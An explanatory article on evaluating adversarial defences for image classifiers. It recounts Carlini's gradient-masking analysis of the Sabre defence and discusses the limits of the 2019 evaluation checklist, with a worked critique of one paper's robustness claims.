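The first version of Sabre was already differentiable, so the attack did not need BPDA. The evaluation code treated the filter as if it returned its input unchanged, which discarded information the attack needed. Diallo and Patras said they had included BPDA only to make sure the code was differentiable.

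The second version rounded each pixel with a function intended to have a gradient. For a pixel value x, after scaling, its output was

⌊x⌋ − e·x + (0 or 1)

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down and e is a small constant. The first and last terms are flat except at jumps, so the slope everywhere else is −e. Increasing a pixel slightly lowered the output, although increasing it enough to reach the next level would raise it. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so however small e was, the attack moved every pixel at full speed in the wrong direction. Carlini called this the most extreme gradient masking the author had ever seen.

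The attack did not completely break this version on MNIST, but it succeeded more often than the 13% mentioned earlier for black-or-white rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre seemed to make the model less robust. The CIFAR-10 result was for a model that Carlini trained with the published code, because the authors had not yet supplied theirs.

They supplied one in late May 2024, with the third version, which changed about 300 lines. It rounded values to eight levels, so PGD had a gradient of zero and Sabre appeared to have 90% accuracy. The fourth version, in June, removed all the rounding, but its gradients pointed backwards. Carlini doesn't know why, and suggests it may be because the authors retrained the model.

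Carlini says the authors first called the rounding a necessary part of Sabre that they had left out of the code by mistake, but later said the paper had used the fourth version, which has no rounding. He doubts this because that version kept 100% accuracy under PGD, while the paper reported 93%. The correspondence is known only from Carlini's account, and the authors' published reply addresses the criticisms of the paper, not the later attacks. The main finding doesn't depend on the correspondence, because anyone with the code can make the same one-line changes and run it.

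### Using a checklist

To point out the impossible results in the Sabre paper, Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a picture of part of the paper, and asked for one thing that suggested a flawed evaluation. GPT-4 identified both the accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and the rise in accuracy under attack. Diallo and Patras objected that language models make factual errors and should not judge research papers, but Carlini had checked these two answers and both were right.

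The checklist worked well here because a failed item can be enough to discredit an evaluation. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations that it would have exposed. But they call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient", and its first instruction is not to follow it mindlessly. They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and they point out that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences, does not pass them all. They also expected the common mistakes to change after 2019.

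A completed checklist is therefore much weaker evidence than a failed one. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, for example, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers against a second network that learns to produce the attacks. They answer the checklist item by item in an appendix and present this as showing that their evaluation is trustworthy.

Some of the answers are useful. They tried 100,000 random perturbations per CIFAR-10 image, for instance, and showed that PGD eventually succeeds every time as the budget grows. Others are less informative than they look:

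- The entry for the threat model mostly lists things that the defence doesn't contain, such as a detector. The budget and the attacker's access to the model appear elsewhere in the paper.
- Four entries, including the one on convergence, refer to the same figure, which covers only CIFAR-100.
- The entry on black-box attacks refers to networks trained with a smaller attack generator than the one behind the main results.
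- There is no entry for releasing code and models. A footnote promises the code after acceptance.

They also report the worst of five runs with different random seeds. If all five attacked the same network, counting only the images that survived every run would have given a lower and more accurate figure.

The most serious problem is in a second set of experiments, where Jiang and colleagues added their method to an existing defence called adversarial interpolation training. They measured the existing defence alone at 75.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD and 67.84% under 100 steps. Their lowest figure for it was 61.69%, under 100 steps of an attack with a different loss. RobustBench's 2020 snapshot lists the same defence at 36.45%. The two networks had slightly different architectures, but that is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap, so their attacks were probably too weak for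 this kind of defence.

Their improved version had 73.46% accuracy under the same attacks, well above the best model in the 2020 ranking. Since those attacks had probably given much too high a figure for the original defence's robustness, this result is poor evidence that the improved version is robust.

In the paper's own results, the original defence's accuracy fell by more than seven points between 20 and 100 steps of PGD, so the 20-step attack had clearly not converged, and nothing showed that 100 steps were enough. The convergence entry didn't reveal this because it referred to other models. Reviewers can avoid the problem by asking for a number in each entry, measured on the model that the claim is about. For convergence, that would be the model's accuracy at 100 and 200 steps.
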